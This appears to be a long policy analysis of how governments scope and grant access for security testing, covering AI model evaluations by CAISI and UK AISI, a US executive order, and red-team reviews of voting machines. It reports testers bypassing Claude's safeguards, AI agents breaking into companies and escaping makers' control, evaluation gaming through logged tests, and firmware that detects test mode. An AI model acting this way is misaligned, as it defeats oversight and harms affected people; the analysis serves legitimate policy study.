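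The programme gives outsiders much more independence in choosing what to test than a bounty does. They can examine any public system, and no official can steer them towards five well-kept websites. But unpaid volunteers choose systems that interest them or where they expect to find something quickly. A system may be in scope for years without any competent person examining it, and the totals would not show this. The restriction to publicly accessible systems also excludes most of what an enemy would want to reach after getting in, such as internal networks and weapons.

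The department's suppliers are another gap. In 2016 the department promised incentives for contractors to open their own systems to testing. Contractors can now join a separate disclosure programme by accepting terms of service and uploading lists of their assets. The programme received 231 submissions in 2025 and processed 128 actionable reports, according to DC3. That is a small number for a large industry. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a set of expert comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Rosen and O'Brien write that small firms make up roughly 80% of the defense industrial base and often lack the resources to defend themselves. They add that Chinese groups have broken into small firms to reach larger targets.

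The Defense Digital Service, the small Pentagon technology team that had run the bounties, clashed with Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency in 2025. In April, nearly all the team's members were resigning, according to The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE*. Republic World's *Pentagon Innovation Unit Collapses as Staff Resigns Due to DOGE* reported that 11 of its 14 employees took a deferred resignation offer. A Pentagon spokesperson suggested that the Pentagon's chief AI office would absorb the team's work.

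DC3's *Annual Report 2025*, dated April 2026, records that the Defense Digital Service had dissolved and that DC3's disclosure programme had taken over the Hack the Pentagon bug bounties. DC3 has asked for money for the bounties in the budget for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027, though it may find funds sooner. Until the bounties are funded, the Pentagon has a well-established way for volunteers to report flaws they happen to notice, but a much less certain way to direct paid hackers to the systems it most needs to check.

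### What the American AI agreements cover

A sponsor of AI testing has to choose which models to test and which risks to look for. A tester who spends three weeks checking whether a model can break into computers may learn nothing about whether it reveals people's medical records.

CAISI's first agreements with developers, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not cover the other frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the tests.

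In the June 2025 statement that created CAISI in its present form, the US Department of Commerce told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The statement does not mention bias or privacy. The department also told the centre to study rival countries' AI, which led to evaluations of Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained in the same statement that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security.

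The list tells CAISI to assess the capabilities of both American and foreign models, but the item on backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" refers only to adversaries' systems. Safety researchers worry about covert behaviour in any advanced model, including one that its developer trained in good faith. The words "such as" before the examples of demonstrable risks let CAISI look for such behaviour in American models too, but a director short of staff will probably start with the risks the secretary named.

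On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering research and testing before and after release. In the announcement, NIST also disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say which clauses had changed. At least formally, then, a political instruction about what to test became part of agreements that companies had signed under a previous president. Later that month the Commerce Department removed its web page about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer. In an August letter, Khanna (2026), Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, asked for the justification for the removal and an explanation of the changes in CAISI's leadership and the halt to its reports.

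CAISI often tests models with reduced or no safeguards, which changes what a test measures. If such a model explains how to make a nerve agent, the government learns that the model has the knowledge, but not whether a criminal could get the same answer from the version on sale. A sponsor who wants to know both has to include both versions in the testing.

Classified testing lets CAISI cover risks that it could not safely examine in the open, but outsiders then struggle to learn even which risks it tested for. CAISI's figure of more than 40 evaluations doesn't help much, because it counts completed evaluations, whether or not they were published. Forty evaluations could mean 40 models with one hacking test each, or five models with eight different tests each. To judge coverage, a reader would need at least a list of the models and risks tested.

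Some public evidence suggests that CAISI's work goes beyond hacking. In October 2026 Scale, a company that supplies AI developers with data and tests, published the DualChem benchmark through a partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry.

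### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The newest American testing scheme has a narrower scope. President Trump set it up on 2 June 2026 in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

The classified process that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA run under paragraph (a) covers only models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies must set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the paragraph mentions no other kind of capability. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would therefore stay below the threshold. CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement, but the order's early-access arrangements would not apply.

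The director of the NSA makes "such a determination", which, read strictly, means setting the threshold. Rosen and O'Brien and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) take the phrase to mean that the director also decides which individual models are covered. The two readings are close in practice, since whoever sets a secret threshold largely determines which models are above it. The director must consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The list does not include anyone from the Commerce Department, where CAISI's scientists work. The department has only a consulting role in section 3 as a whole, through the director of NIST.

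The federation objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. This would improve the quality of the benchmark, because a second group of experts might notice that a hacking test was too easy or measured the wrong skill. But the centres work under contract to the same government and would be checking a cyber benchmark, so they would bring some independent judgement to it while adding very little independence to the choice of what is tested.

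Paragraph (b) describes a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early to strengthen cybersecurity, and the government helps choose them.

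The government's window can open up to 30 days before a developer gives a model to its first partners, not 30 days before public release, as many reports say. Suppose a developer gives a model to partners such as banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. The window could open on 1 September and would close on 1 October, two months before the public got the model. The developer might retrain the model or change its safeguards in that time, and the order does not provide for a second examination. Even the Congressional Research Service, which gives the rule correctly in its summary, later describes the window as time to examine models "before public release", which is literally true but omits the gap between the two releases.

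Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for two days would comply with the wording. Theo Bearman, one of the experts in Rosen and O'Brien's collection, points out that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies allowed them. A short window narrows the scope of testing in practice, because testers drop the slowest or least familiar tests first.

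Joe O'Brien notes that developers use their most capable models internally first, often long before release, and may never release some of them. The access window counts back from a planned release to partners, so a model with no planned release has no window, although its developer could volunteer it for assessment during development. Internal use can also be dangerous, particularly if the model is being used to help build its successor.

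*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline. Its tests are cybersecurity assessments, as the order required. The government had not published the framework, so in mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models it covers among the unanswered questions. Developers can also stay out of the scheme, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major companies do so or if the criteria for covered models are too narrow.

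### Britain's change of remit

Britain was more open about narrowing its testers' priorities. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed UK AISI in February 2025, the government said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also created a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

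The practical change was small because bias had never been the institute's main work, and excluding a subject openly is more honest than doing so silently. But a later minister could just as easily drop a subject more central to the institute's work.

In Britain, "security" has turned out to have a broad meaning. UK AISI still works on loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Its November 2026 letter to the prime minister was largely about this danger. The American order also has "security" in its title, but it requires agencies to measure only one capability, hacking. A testing body's list of tests is therefore a much better guide to its scope than its name.

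### The case for and against a national security focus

The main reason for government testers to concentrate on national security is that few others have the secret knowledge this testing requires. The harms at stake are also among the gravest. A biased hiring tool treats many people unfairly but can be corrected, while a successful biological attack could kill huge numbers of people before anyone had time to respond.

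CAISI also has limited staff and a small budget, and would do its work badly if it tried to cover everything. Brianna Rosen accepts the order's focus on hacking partly because it starts to build institutions that will be needed as AI systems become more capable. Bearman, from the same think tank, calls the focus understandable but wants the definition of a covered model to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, as well as the ability to speed up AI research. That would widen the order's scope while keeping it within national security.

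Critics worry about risks that fall outside a security focus. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. The shift matters less if others can test for the risks that the government drops.

Researchers outside government can often test for bias themselves. They can send a public chatbot thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the answers. They need neither secret information nor a minister's approval of the question. This works less well for a system that a bank or a benefits office has adapted and runs in private, because outsiders can't send it anything. Somebody with legal powers would have to compel access, though that need not be the body that tests for bioweapons. Members of Congress have proposed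 mandatory testing of certain AI models before deployment, for example in the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which has not become law.

Privacy is harder for outsiders to test. They can try to make a released model repeat personal details from its training data, but they usually can't see that data, so they may be unable to tell a real leaked address from one the model invented. A government tester with access to the developer's records could check, but only if someone has included privacy in the scope of the test.

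The strongest objection concerns loss of control, because testing for it requires much the same privileged access as testing for weapons. Developers may first see dangerous behaviour in unreleased models, which most outsiders cannot examine. Loss of control also fits most reasonable definitions of national security. The White House finished its framework only weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into real companies, as Stanciuc reported. Yet a benchmark of hacking ability measures whether a model could break into a company, and does not directly measure whether it would do so unprompted.

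After further reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, had pressed in October for independent testing. They wanted agencies to test models more rigorously for security threats and "sandbox evasion", according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). A sandbox is the closed environment in which developers run a model to keep it from affecting anything outside, so these tests would cover at least one part of loss of control.

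A sponsor can focus on security and still guard against missing other important risks. It can publish a list of the risks it has left out, with a reason for each, so that other testers know where to look. It can also reserve a share of the testers' time, perhaps a fifth, for whatever they consider most worrying. Both take few resources, and the second gives the testers some independence in choosing what to test, even when ministers set the rest of the agenda.

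Neither measure is likely to deal with misuse by the state. On 5 June 2026, three days after signing the order, President Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, the systems they adopt must be controllable and operate within the law. But the Pentagon and the NSA will be using these models while helping to decide what the government tests them for, and they have little reason to ask how well a model could help officials monitor journalists or sort citizens by their political views.

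The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI risks. A better-run government would still have this problem, because no agency is a good judge of how it might abuse its own tools. A test for state misuse needs a sponsor outside the executive, such as a legislature's auditors, with the legal power to obtain the models that agencies actually use.

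## Giving testers access, time and rules

Once a sponsor has chosen a target, it has to get hold of the system and tell the testers how they may attack it. The source code, the instructions that programmers write and computers run, is usually the most valuable thing it can give them. Testers can read it to see how a password check works and look for mistakes. If they have only the finished product, they have to work this out from its behaviour, which takes longer but is closer to what most attackers must do. Readers therefore can't tell much from the fact that testing lasted three weeks unless they also know what the testers had to work with.

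A sponsor can let a red team pick locks, trick staff and act as a corrupt employee, or forbid all of these. It can put the testers in touch with the owner's engineers, who may save them days of setup but will also learn what to expect from the test. It will probably ask the testers to sign a confidentiality agreement, because owners rarely hand over trade secrets without one.

Strict terms can make a weak system look safe, while generous terms lead to complaints that the testers had advantages no real attacker would have. Voting machine vendors made this complaint about California's 2007 review, and we can use later tests to judge how far they were right.

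### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

Debra Bowen, California's secretary of state and chief election official, ordered the review to re-examine voting systems that the state had already certified. Bishop and Wagner (2007) write in *Risks of E-voting* that vendors had often responded to requests for independent review by insisting that their code was confidential. Bowen could overrule them because state law and the agreements that many vendors had signed to get certified let her office review a system at any time and charge the vendor for the review (California Secretary of State, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2007). A vendor that refused could lose its certification, or keep it only if officials checked every paper record from its machines by hand.

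Bowen's office expected to spend about $262,000 on each system, with the vendor paying half. The vendors had no say in who did the testing, which avoided the main fault of Gujarat's old pollution audits. The office contracted with the University of California, where Matt Bishop led the red teams and David Wagner led the source code review. They recruited specialists from universities and companies around the country, including some who had never worked on voting machines. All of them signed non-disclosure agreements, and most of the work took place in secure rooms at the secretary of state's offices in Sacramento.

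Bishop and Wagner write that Bowen gave them all the equipment, source code and technical information her office had. The red teams could look for any weakness they liked, including those that rich adversaries or conspirators inside a vendor could exploit. They tested systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia.

Time was much scarcer. Under the plan, each team would have at least three weeks to test and write a draft report. The red team for Sequoia's system, eight people from the university's Santa Barbara campus, tested from 12 June to 10 July. Their public report, *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System* by Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues, calls this "a very limited amount of time" and the evaluation incomplete. The red team for Diebold's system likewise described its list of flaws as a "minimal set", in a passage quoted in CTVotersCount's *University of California Red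 Team Reports to the Secretary of State*. Bishop's own assessment, quoted in Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, was that "the major problem with this study is time".

### What the California teams found

All three red teams broke into their systems. The Sequoia team's most worrying attack began with an infected USB stick left among those a county election office used. When someone plugged it into the computer that prepared the election, a hidden program ran automatically and altered the memory cartridges that carried the ballot to the voting machines. Each cartridge then replaced the machine's built-in software (firmware).

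Before an election, officials tested these machines' counting in a special mode. The malicious firmware could detect that mode and count correctly until the test was over. On election day it changed some votes and printed the changed version on the paper record. If a voter noticed, the machine let them correct the ballot and stopped changing votes for a while. Vigna and colleagues point out that if most voters didn't check their printouts, a later hand audit could not detect the fraud, because the paper and electronic counts would agree.

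The team built and tested this attack, got past the seals that Sequoia's representatives had fitted, and opened other equipment by removing a few screws. It also found a command that reset a counter inside the machine, though Sequoia had described the counter as tamper-proof.

Eight months earlier, Pacific Design Engineering, a firm hired by Alameda County, had called Sequoia's system "inherently secure". The firm had counted the county's planned precautions in the system's favour and reasoned that attackers would struggle with the voting machine because its operating system was not publicly available. Vigna and colleagues found that this operating system had a simple memory layout, which made their attack easier to write.

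The source code teams found out why such attacks worked. *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, Wagner's slides presenting the results, explains that Sequoia's home-made password encryption just added three letters to the end of the password. One of Diebold's passwords was "diebold". Hart's polling-place machines would overwrite their own software on an instruction from the county's central computer, without checking that the instruction was genuine. In all three systems, a virus on one machine could spread to the county's central computer and from there to other machines.

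Reading the code also revealed flaws that a team trying to change votes might never have looked for. Diebold's machine stored votes in the order people cast them, with the time attached. An official who knew the order in which people voted could work out how each person voted.

### Were the conditions unrealistic?

Sequoia objected, in a statement quoted by the political blog Daily Kos, that the red team had faced no "Blue Team", a group of defenders following normal election security practice. The omission was deliberate. According to *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007), the teams were to make no assumptions about safeguards that vendors, counties or the state might have added around the machines.

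Sequoia was right that this limits the findings. A tester who opens an unguarded machine has not shown that anyone could do the same in a polling station full of people. The review established what the machines could withstand by themselves, but did not estimate how likely an attack on a real election was to succeed.

The complaint is much weaker as a defence of the machines. The rules assumed an attacker who knew the source code, but Vigna and colleagues write that all their attacks could be carried out without it. Bishop and Wagner add that, with some of the machines, someone casting a ballot would need less than a minute to plant malicious software. Blaze (2007), who led the source code team for Sequoia's system, called the criticism of the red teams unfair. In a passage that Schneier reproduced, Blaze argued that the teams had succeeded without cheating, because the built-in defences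 "simply don't work properly".

The source code reports that supported this reply came out on 2 August, three days after the public hearing where the vendors responded. California law required Bowen to decide by 3 August. The state therefore took comments on the red team results before the public could read the best evidence on whether those results were fair.

On 3 August Bowen withdrew approval of all three systems and reapproved them with conditions, according to the California Secretary of State. Each polling place could have only one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen machine, mainly for voters with disabilities, and counties had to check every vote from those machines by hand against the paper records. EFF, a digital rights group, reported that Hart's system had lighter audit rules and no such limit on machines.

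Bowen also withdrew approval of a system from a fourth vendor, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), that the teams had not tested that summer, so the threat to decertify vendors' unexamined systems was evidently real. Testers reported on the ES&S system in October, and it got conditional approval in January 2008.

### Ohio's parallel teams

Ohio's secretary of state, Jennifer Brunner, began a similar review, called EVEREST, the same year. It covered systems from ES&S, Hart and Premier, the new name of Diebold's election business. *Project EVEREST* (Brunner, 2007) describes the design as "parallel independent testing". MicroSolved, a commercial security firm, attacked all three systems without source code. Three academic teams examined the same products with access to the source code. They came from Pennsylvania State University, the University of Pennsylvania and WebWise Security, a group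 of consultants in Santa Barbara.

Both groups found serious weaknesses in every system, so Ohio's main conclusion did not depend on giving anyone the source code. But their detailed findings differed. MicroSolved judged Hart's electronic voting machines and the unit that controlled them "quite resistant to physical attack" and could not get into their operating systems, though it noticed a possible problem with the codes that admit voters. The academic report, *EVEREST* (McDaniel, Butler and colleagues, 2007), lists ways to alter the vote count inside these machines, erase votes and logs through an open connection, and automate voting completely. A sponsor that had hired only MicroSolved would have thought much better of this part of Hart's system.

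Access to source code may not explain the whole difference. The academics could also build on California's published findings about Hart, and one team set out to confirm earlier results. Premier let that team read California's unredacted reports on Premier's system. McDaniel and colleagues themselves say that people with only limited access to the equipment could have found most of the problems.

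Ohio also did more than California to answer the objection that Sequoia had raised there. It told the academic teams to consider the state's election procedures and look for others that might block each attack. They found some, but for many flaws they found no practical procedure that would be enough. They wrote that procedural changes were unlikely to improve the security of the ES&S system much without substantial re-engineering. This is better evidence against the vendors' objection than anything from California, although the academics also did not study how likely an attack was.

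Brunner then had election officials from 12 counties, evenly divided between the parties, review the reports. The three who reviewed MicroSolved's work rated it highly but doubted that all the attacks on Hart's system were possible. Their doubts were useful because officials know what happens in a polling station. But all three ran elections on Premier machines, so a harsh report on those machines reflected on their own equipment.

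Accounts of the vendors' cooperation differ. Brunner's report says that manufacturers pledged their support, supplied equipment for free and answered questions throughout. According to McDaniel and colleagues, work was supposed to begin in early September, but the source code arrived on 1 October and a usable set of equipment about ten days later. Some items came as late as November. Important code was still missing when the nine-week review ended, and software updates that Hart and Premier had promised did not arrive in time for testing.

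Both accounts can be true, since a company can be polite and helpful and still deliver late. A sponsor can protect testing time by starting the testing period only when the testers confirm that they have everything on an agreed list. Ohio either had no such rule or did not enforce it, and its testers lost part of their time waiting.

Another weakness of the contracts was that the academics worked as subcontractors of SysTest, a federally accredited laboratory of the kind that vendors hire to get their machines certified. Nothing in the academics' very critical report suggests that SysTest softened it, but a direct contract with the state would have avoided involving a company with possible business ties to the vendors.

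Brunner recommended banning touchscreen voting machines and counting paper ballots centrally, according to The Brad Blog's *‘CRITICAL SECURITY FAILURES’ LEADS OHIO SEC. OF STATE TO RECOMMEND BAN*.

### Washington's open invitation

In 2010 the District of Columbia wanted to let overseas voters return their ballots through a website. Before using it in the November election, officials held a mock election and invited anyone to attack the site. The software was open source, so outsiders could read the code without signing anything.

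*Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012) describes how a University of Michigan team found a way in after a few hours of reading. To encrypt each uploaded ballot, the server passed the file's name to the command line without checking the end of the name for anything dangerous, so a voter could put a command there and the server would run it. The team used this to replace every ballot already cast, change those that arrived later and learn how nearly everyone had voted.

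The team also found real voters' login details for the coming election in a 937-page document on the server. Although the team changed the "Thank You" page to play the university's fight song, officials took nearly two business days to notice the break-in. Their intrusion detection equipment could not read the encrypted traffic that carried the attack.

Washington's defenders were running a live system in a test they had announced themselves, and they missed the attack. California's red teams could not have shown this, because their tests had no defenders. Sequoia had complained that this absence made California's results look too bad, but Washington's experience suggests that including defenders doesn't necessarily make the results much better. Officials suspended the trial, citing "usability issues", and dropped online ballot return for the election.

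Washington, D.C. deserves credit for unusually open rules, but it gave testers only three days' notice. Halderman, the professor who led the Michigan team, told the city council that he knew of no other team that was seriously engaged in the security testing throughout (Halderman, 2010, *J. Alex Halderman Testimony to D.C. City Council on Internet Voting Hack*). If the Michigan team had been busy that week, officials might have seen an uneventful four-day trial and used the system in a real election.

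Schneier, in *Hacking Trial Breaks D.C. Internet Voting System*, worried that people would think passing an open hacking contest "means something". A sponsor cannot learn from an open invitation alone how hard anyone tried. A sponsor that wants to rely on a clean result should pay at least one competent team to attack the system for a known number of days, and ask other participants to record their hours.

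### Switzerland's public intrusion test

The Swiss federal government and cantons required a public test of Swiss Post's new online voting system before its first use. The test ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019, and more than 3,000 people took part, according to Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover ‘significant’ flaw in Swiss Post e-voting*. The federal government and cantons contributed 250,000 Swiss francs, and Swiss Post decided what to pay for each successful attack.

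The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* lists the limits on the test. Participants were not allowed to flood the system with traffic or attack the cantons or the printing companies. They would not be paid for breaking into voters' computers or tricking people with fake messages. The Chancellery argued that a public test could not realistically simulate people's mistakes and that there were better ways to control some of these risks. That argument is reasonable, but with these limits, a test that found no flaws would have covered only part of what a real attacker could try.

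Swiss Post also published the source code, with terms of use and a policy for disclosing flaws. Such terms usually require coordinated disclosure. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira had not accepted Swiss Post's terms. According to The Daily Swig's *Until we can get beyond foolish publicity stunts*, they had begun examining the code before the official test opened, and they found three critical flaws.

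The best-known flaw was in the part of the system meant to prove that nobody had tampered with the votes. The system shuffled the encrypted votes to keep ballots secret, then produced a mathematical proof that the same votes had come out as went in. According to CyberScoop, the researchers showed that an attacker could replace real votes with false ones and still produce a proof that passed the check. The attacker would have needed some other way to gain access to the system, but the proof was meant to catch attackers who already had that access.

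The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) credited the discovery to "testers" working "in the course of the public intrusion test". A University of Fribourg timeline places the three researchers' reports outside the official test, which fits their earlier start better. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the Swiss model, because the test worked as designed on the Chancellery's account, while on the university's, publishing the code led to the discovery and the test's rules had little to do with it.

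Swiss Post reported in *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) that the electronic ballot box had survived the attacks, but that the errors in the code were serious enough for the company to suspend the system and withhold it from votes in May. The flaws also led to an emergency repair during an election in New South Wales, Australia, according to Open Privacy's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System*.

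Without the published code, the government would probably have known only that thousands of people had attacked the system for a month and that none of them had opened the ballot box. It could easily have taken that as proof that the system was safe.

### The access AI testers need

Testers of AI models face the same choices, but source code is less useful to them. A modern model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can yet read them the way Blaze's team read Sequoia's code. AI testers mainly need to use the model in ways ordinary customers cannot.

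The UK's AI Security Institute set out its access requirements in 2024. It wants the version of the model that the developer will release and a "helpful only" version, which answers harmful requests instead of refusing them. It wants to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off, and to train the model further on particular tasks. It also asks for regular talks with the engineers who know the model best, and for the developer's test results to compare with its own. It does not ask for the model's weights, so even if a developer met every requirement, the institute would have less access than California's teams had.

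UK AISI also wants developers to promise not to log its tests. A developer that recorded the questions could train its next model to answer them safely, and a good score might then show only that the model had been trained on those questions. Sequoia's voting machines had a similar problem, because malicious firmware could detect the official check and count votes correctly while it ran. To keep its tests from being gamed, UK AISI also does not want to reveal its full method, though it accepts that developers need enough information to trust the results and fix the problems it finds.

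Its testing has three levels, with the results of one deciding whether to go on to the next:

- Light tests are automated. They take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- Standard tests take one to two weeks and add manual work, such as inventing new attacks.
- Elevated tests can take several weeks. They include full expert red teaming and sometimes experiments on how much a model helps people with a task.

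These times give a rough way to judge the American framework, which allows the government up to 30 days with a model. Light and standard tests done one after the other would take two to four weeks. That would leave two to 16 days for the elevated tests, which a model would need only if the earlier results were worrying. Testers would therefore be most likely to run out of time on the models that most need long tests.

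UK AISI saves time by writing its methods and most of a draft report before it gets a model. This also protects its independence of judgement, because it decides in advance how to score the results and what kinds of claim it expects to make. It has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but says that how similar the models need to be is still an open scientific question.

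### Promises of access and the 2024 joint tests

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to collaborate with governments on safety testing. Politico reported the following April that most of them had still not given UK AISI access to models before release. In May, UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) described "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-release testing and mentioned one such exercise on an unnamed frontier model. The detailed results UK AISI published that month came from models that were already public.

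These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an agreement to collaborate settles almost none of the terms of testing. A developer could keep such an agreement by sharing a model one day before launch, with its safeguards on and every question logged. California's certification agreements, by contrast, let the state examine a system whenever it chose and bill the vendor.

Access improved later in 2024. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges (45%), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). Testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods. The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned that they had limited time and resources.

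Despite that warning, the successful attack on Claude's safeguards was a firm finding when they published it, because more time could not have undone it. The 45% was only a minimum for o1, because testers with another month might have found better tools or instructions for it. A short test is generally more reliable when it finds a problem than when it doesn't.

By 2026 UK AISI was getting enough access to find several of the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic listed in their safety documents. But its access still depended on the consent of the companies and the US government. In September 2026 it lost access to new American models for 17 days, which was longer than its whole process for light testing. A developer that kept to its launch date during such a gap could release a model before the institute had finished even its quickest checks.

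### Estimating how many flaws remain

When two teams test the same system, a sponsor can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many flaws both have missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 distinct flaws. The first team had already "marked" 10 of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If the second team's findings are a fair sample of all the flaws, then the first team found about two-thirds of the total, and its 20 flaws imply a total of about 30:

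Estimated total = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

So about five flaws remain, though the estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the teams had found eight flaws in common, the estimated total would have been 37.5, and if they had found 12 in common, it would have been 25.

A larger problem is that the method assumes the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Limits set by the sponsor can have the same effect.

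Suppose the system has 60 flaws, 30 of them in parts that nobody can examine without the source code. If the sponsor withholds the code from both teams, they can find only the other 30. If one team finds 20 of those and the other finds 15, they will have about 10 in common, which gives an estimate of 30 flaws in total. If they had searched for all 60 independently and found the same numbers, they would have had only about five in common, and the estimate would have been about 60.

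| How the teams worked | First team | Second team | Found by both | Distinct flaws | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, with everything in reach | 20 | 15 | 5 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Independently, but both without source code | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 30 | 60 |
| Second team confirms the first team's list, then adds five flaws | 20 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 60 |

In the last row, the estimate equals the number of flaws already found, which wrongly implies that none are left. Ohio's review would have had this problem because Penn State's team was deliberately checking flaws that others had reported. Such agreement is good evidence that the known flaws are real, but it is almost no help in estimating how many are unknown.

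Sharing testers between reviews can make their findings less independent, just as sharing rules can. The same eight testers attacked Sequoia's voting system for California and, as WebWise, ES&S's system for Ohio. In both reviews they showed how to steal the vote of someone who leaves before finishing. That may be because both machines had the weakness, but people also tend to look first for what they have found before. A sponsor that counts the two states' reviews as independent would overestimate how widely the testers had searched.

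The same caution applies to joint tests by the British and American institutes. If a developer gives both institutes the same version of a model for the same short period, agreement between their findings is little evidence of what they would find with more time or a less restricted version.

A sponsor can make the comparison more useful by giving two teams the same target but different limits, such as source code for one and an extra month for the other. The sponsor should not give them separate parts of the system, because the teams would then find few or no flaws in common, and the estimate would be far too high or impossible to calculate. If both teams worked under the same restrictions, the sponsor should treat the estimate as a minimum and publish the restrictions beside it.

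## Publishing findings about voting systems

Readers can account for a test's restrictions only if someone publishes them with the findings. For voting machines, that decision often falls to an official who chose the machines and has an election coming up. The official can release the report, cut parts of it, or withhold it. The testers' options for responding depend mostly on what they signed and who else pays them.

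### Three studies of one machine in Maryland

In July 2003 Maryland was committing about $55 million to Diebold touchscreen voting machines. That month Tadayoshi Kohno, Adam Stubblefield, Avi Rubin and Dan Wallach, computer scientists at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities, published *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*. Without state backing or a machine, they worked from source code that Diebold had left on an open website for the same model, the AccuVote-TS. They found that a voter could program a smart card at home and use it to vote repeatedly, and that Diebold had written the same encryption key into the code for every machine.

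Diebold replied that ordinary election procedures would stop such attacks. The researchers couldn't settle that point because they hadn't examined how Maryland ran its elections. Rubin also had to acknowledge holding stock options in VoteHere, which sold rival voting technology, and gave them up. So the team had a financial tie to the industry even without a government sponsor, though other experts could check its claims against the code.

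Governor Robert Ehrlich then ordered a review from SAIC, a large government contractor. The review took about a month and covered Maryland's procedures as well as the technology. SAIC agreed with many of the academics' observations about the code, but said that Rubin did not fully understand Maryland's procedures, which reduced or removed many of the weaknesses. It still judged the system to be at "high risk of compromise" and listed 328 weaknesses, 26 of them critical.

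The state published a redacted version that September. According to press accounts, the full report was nearly 200 pages long and the public version was 38, which would mean that officials withheld about four-fifths of it. The public version kept the "high risk" verdict but omitted much of the evidence for it. Readers could not tell whether a given cut protected the machines or the people buying them. Ehrlich said that because of the report, Maryland's voters would have one of the safest election environments in the country, and he went ahead with the purchase. This was not unreasonable, since he was counting on the repairs that SAIC had recommended, but few people outside the government could judge his decision until an unredacted copy leaked in 2006.

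The legislature's staff commissioned a third study from RABA Technologies, a Maryland firm whose team leader had worked at the NSA. RABA reviewed both earlier reports and ran a short red team exercise in January 2004. Its testers picked the machines' locks in seconds and made their own voter cards. They were also able to break into the central vote-counting computer over a telephone line because nobody had installed Microsoft's security updates. RABA thought the state could use the machines in the March primary if it first made a set of quick repairs. For the longer term, it wanted a thorough rewrite of the software and at least some paper records.

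The legislature's staff published this report, and Diebold announced that the study had validated its equipment for the primary. Diebold's reading was very selective, but because the report was public, any reporter could compare the announcement with the passage about the locks.

SAIC worked for the executive, which was buying the machines, and RABA worked for the legislature that oversaw it, yet both found serious risks that the state needed to fix before voting. There is little sign that the governor's sponsorship softened SAIC's judgement, but it limited how much of SAIC's reasoning others could check. A legislature with its own money and a right to examine the machines can avoid that problem without having to persuade the governor to redact less.

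### Dissent over internet voting for the military

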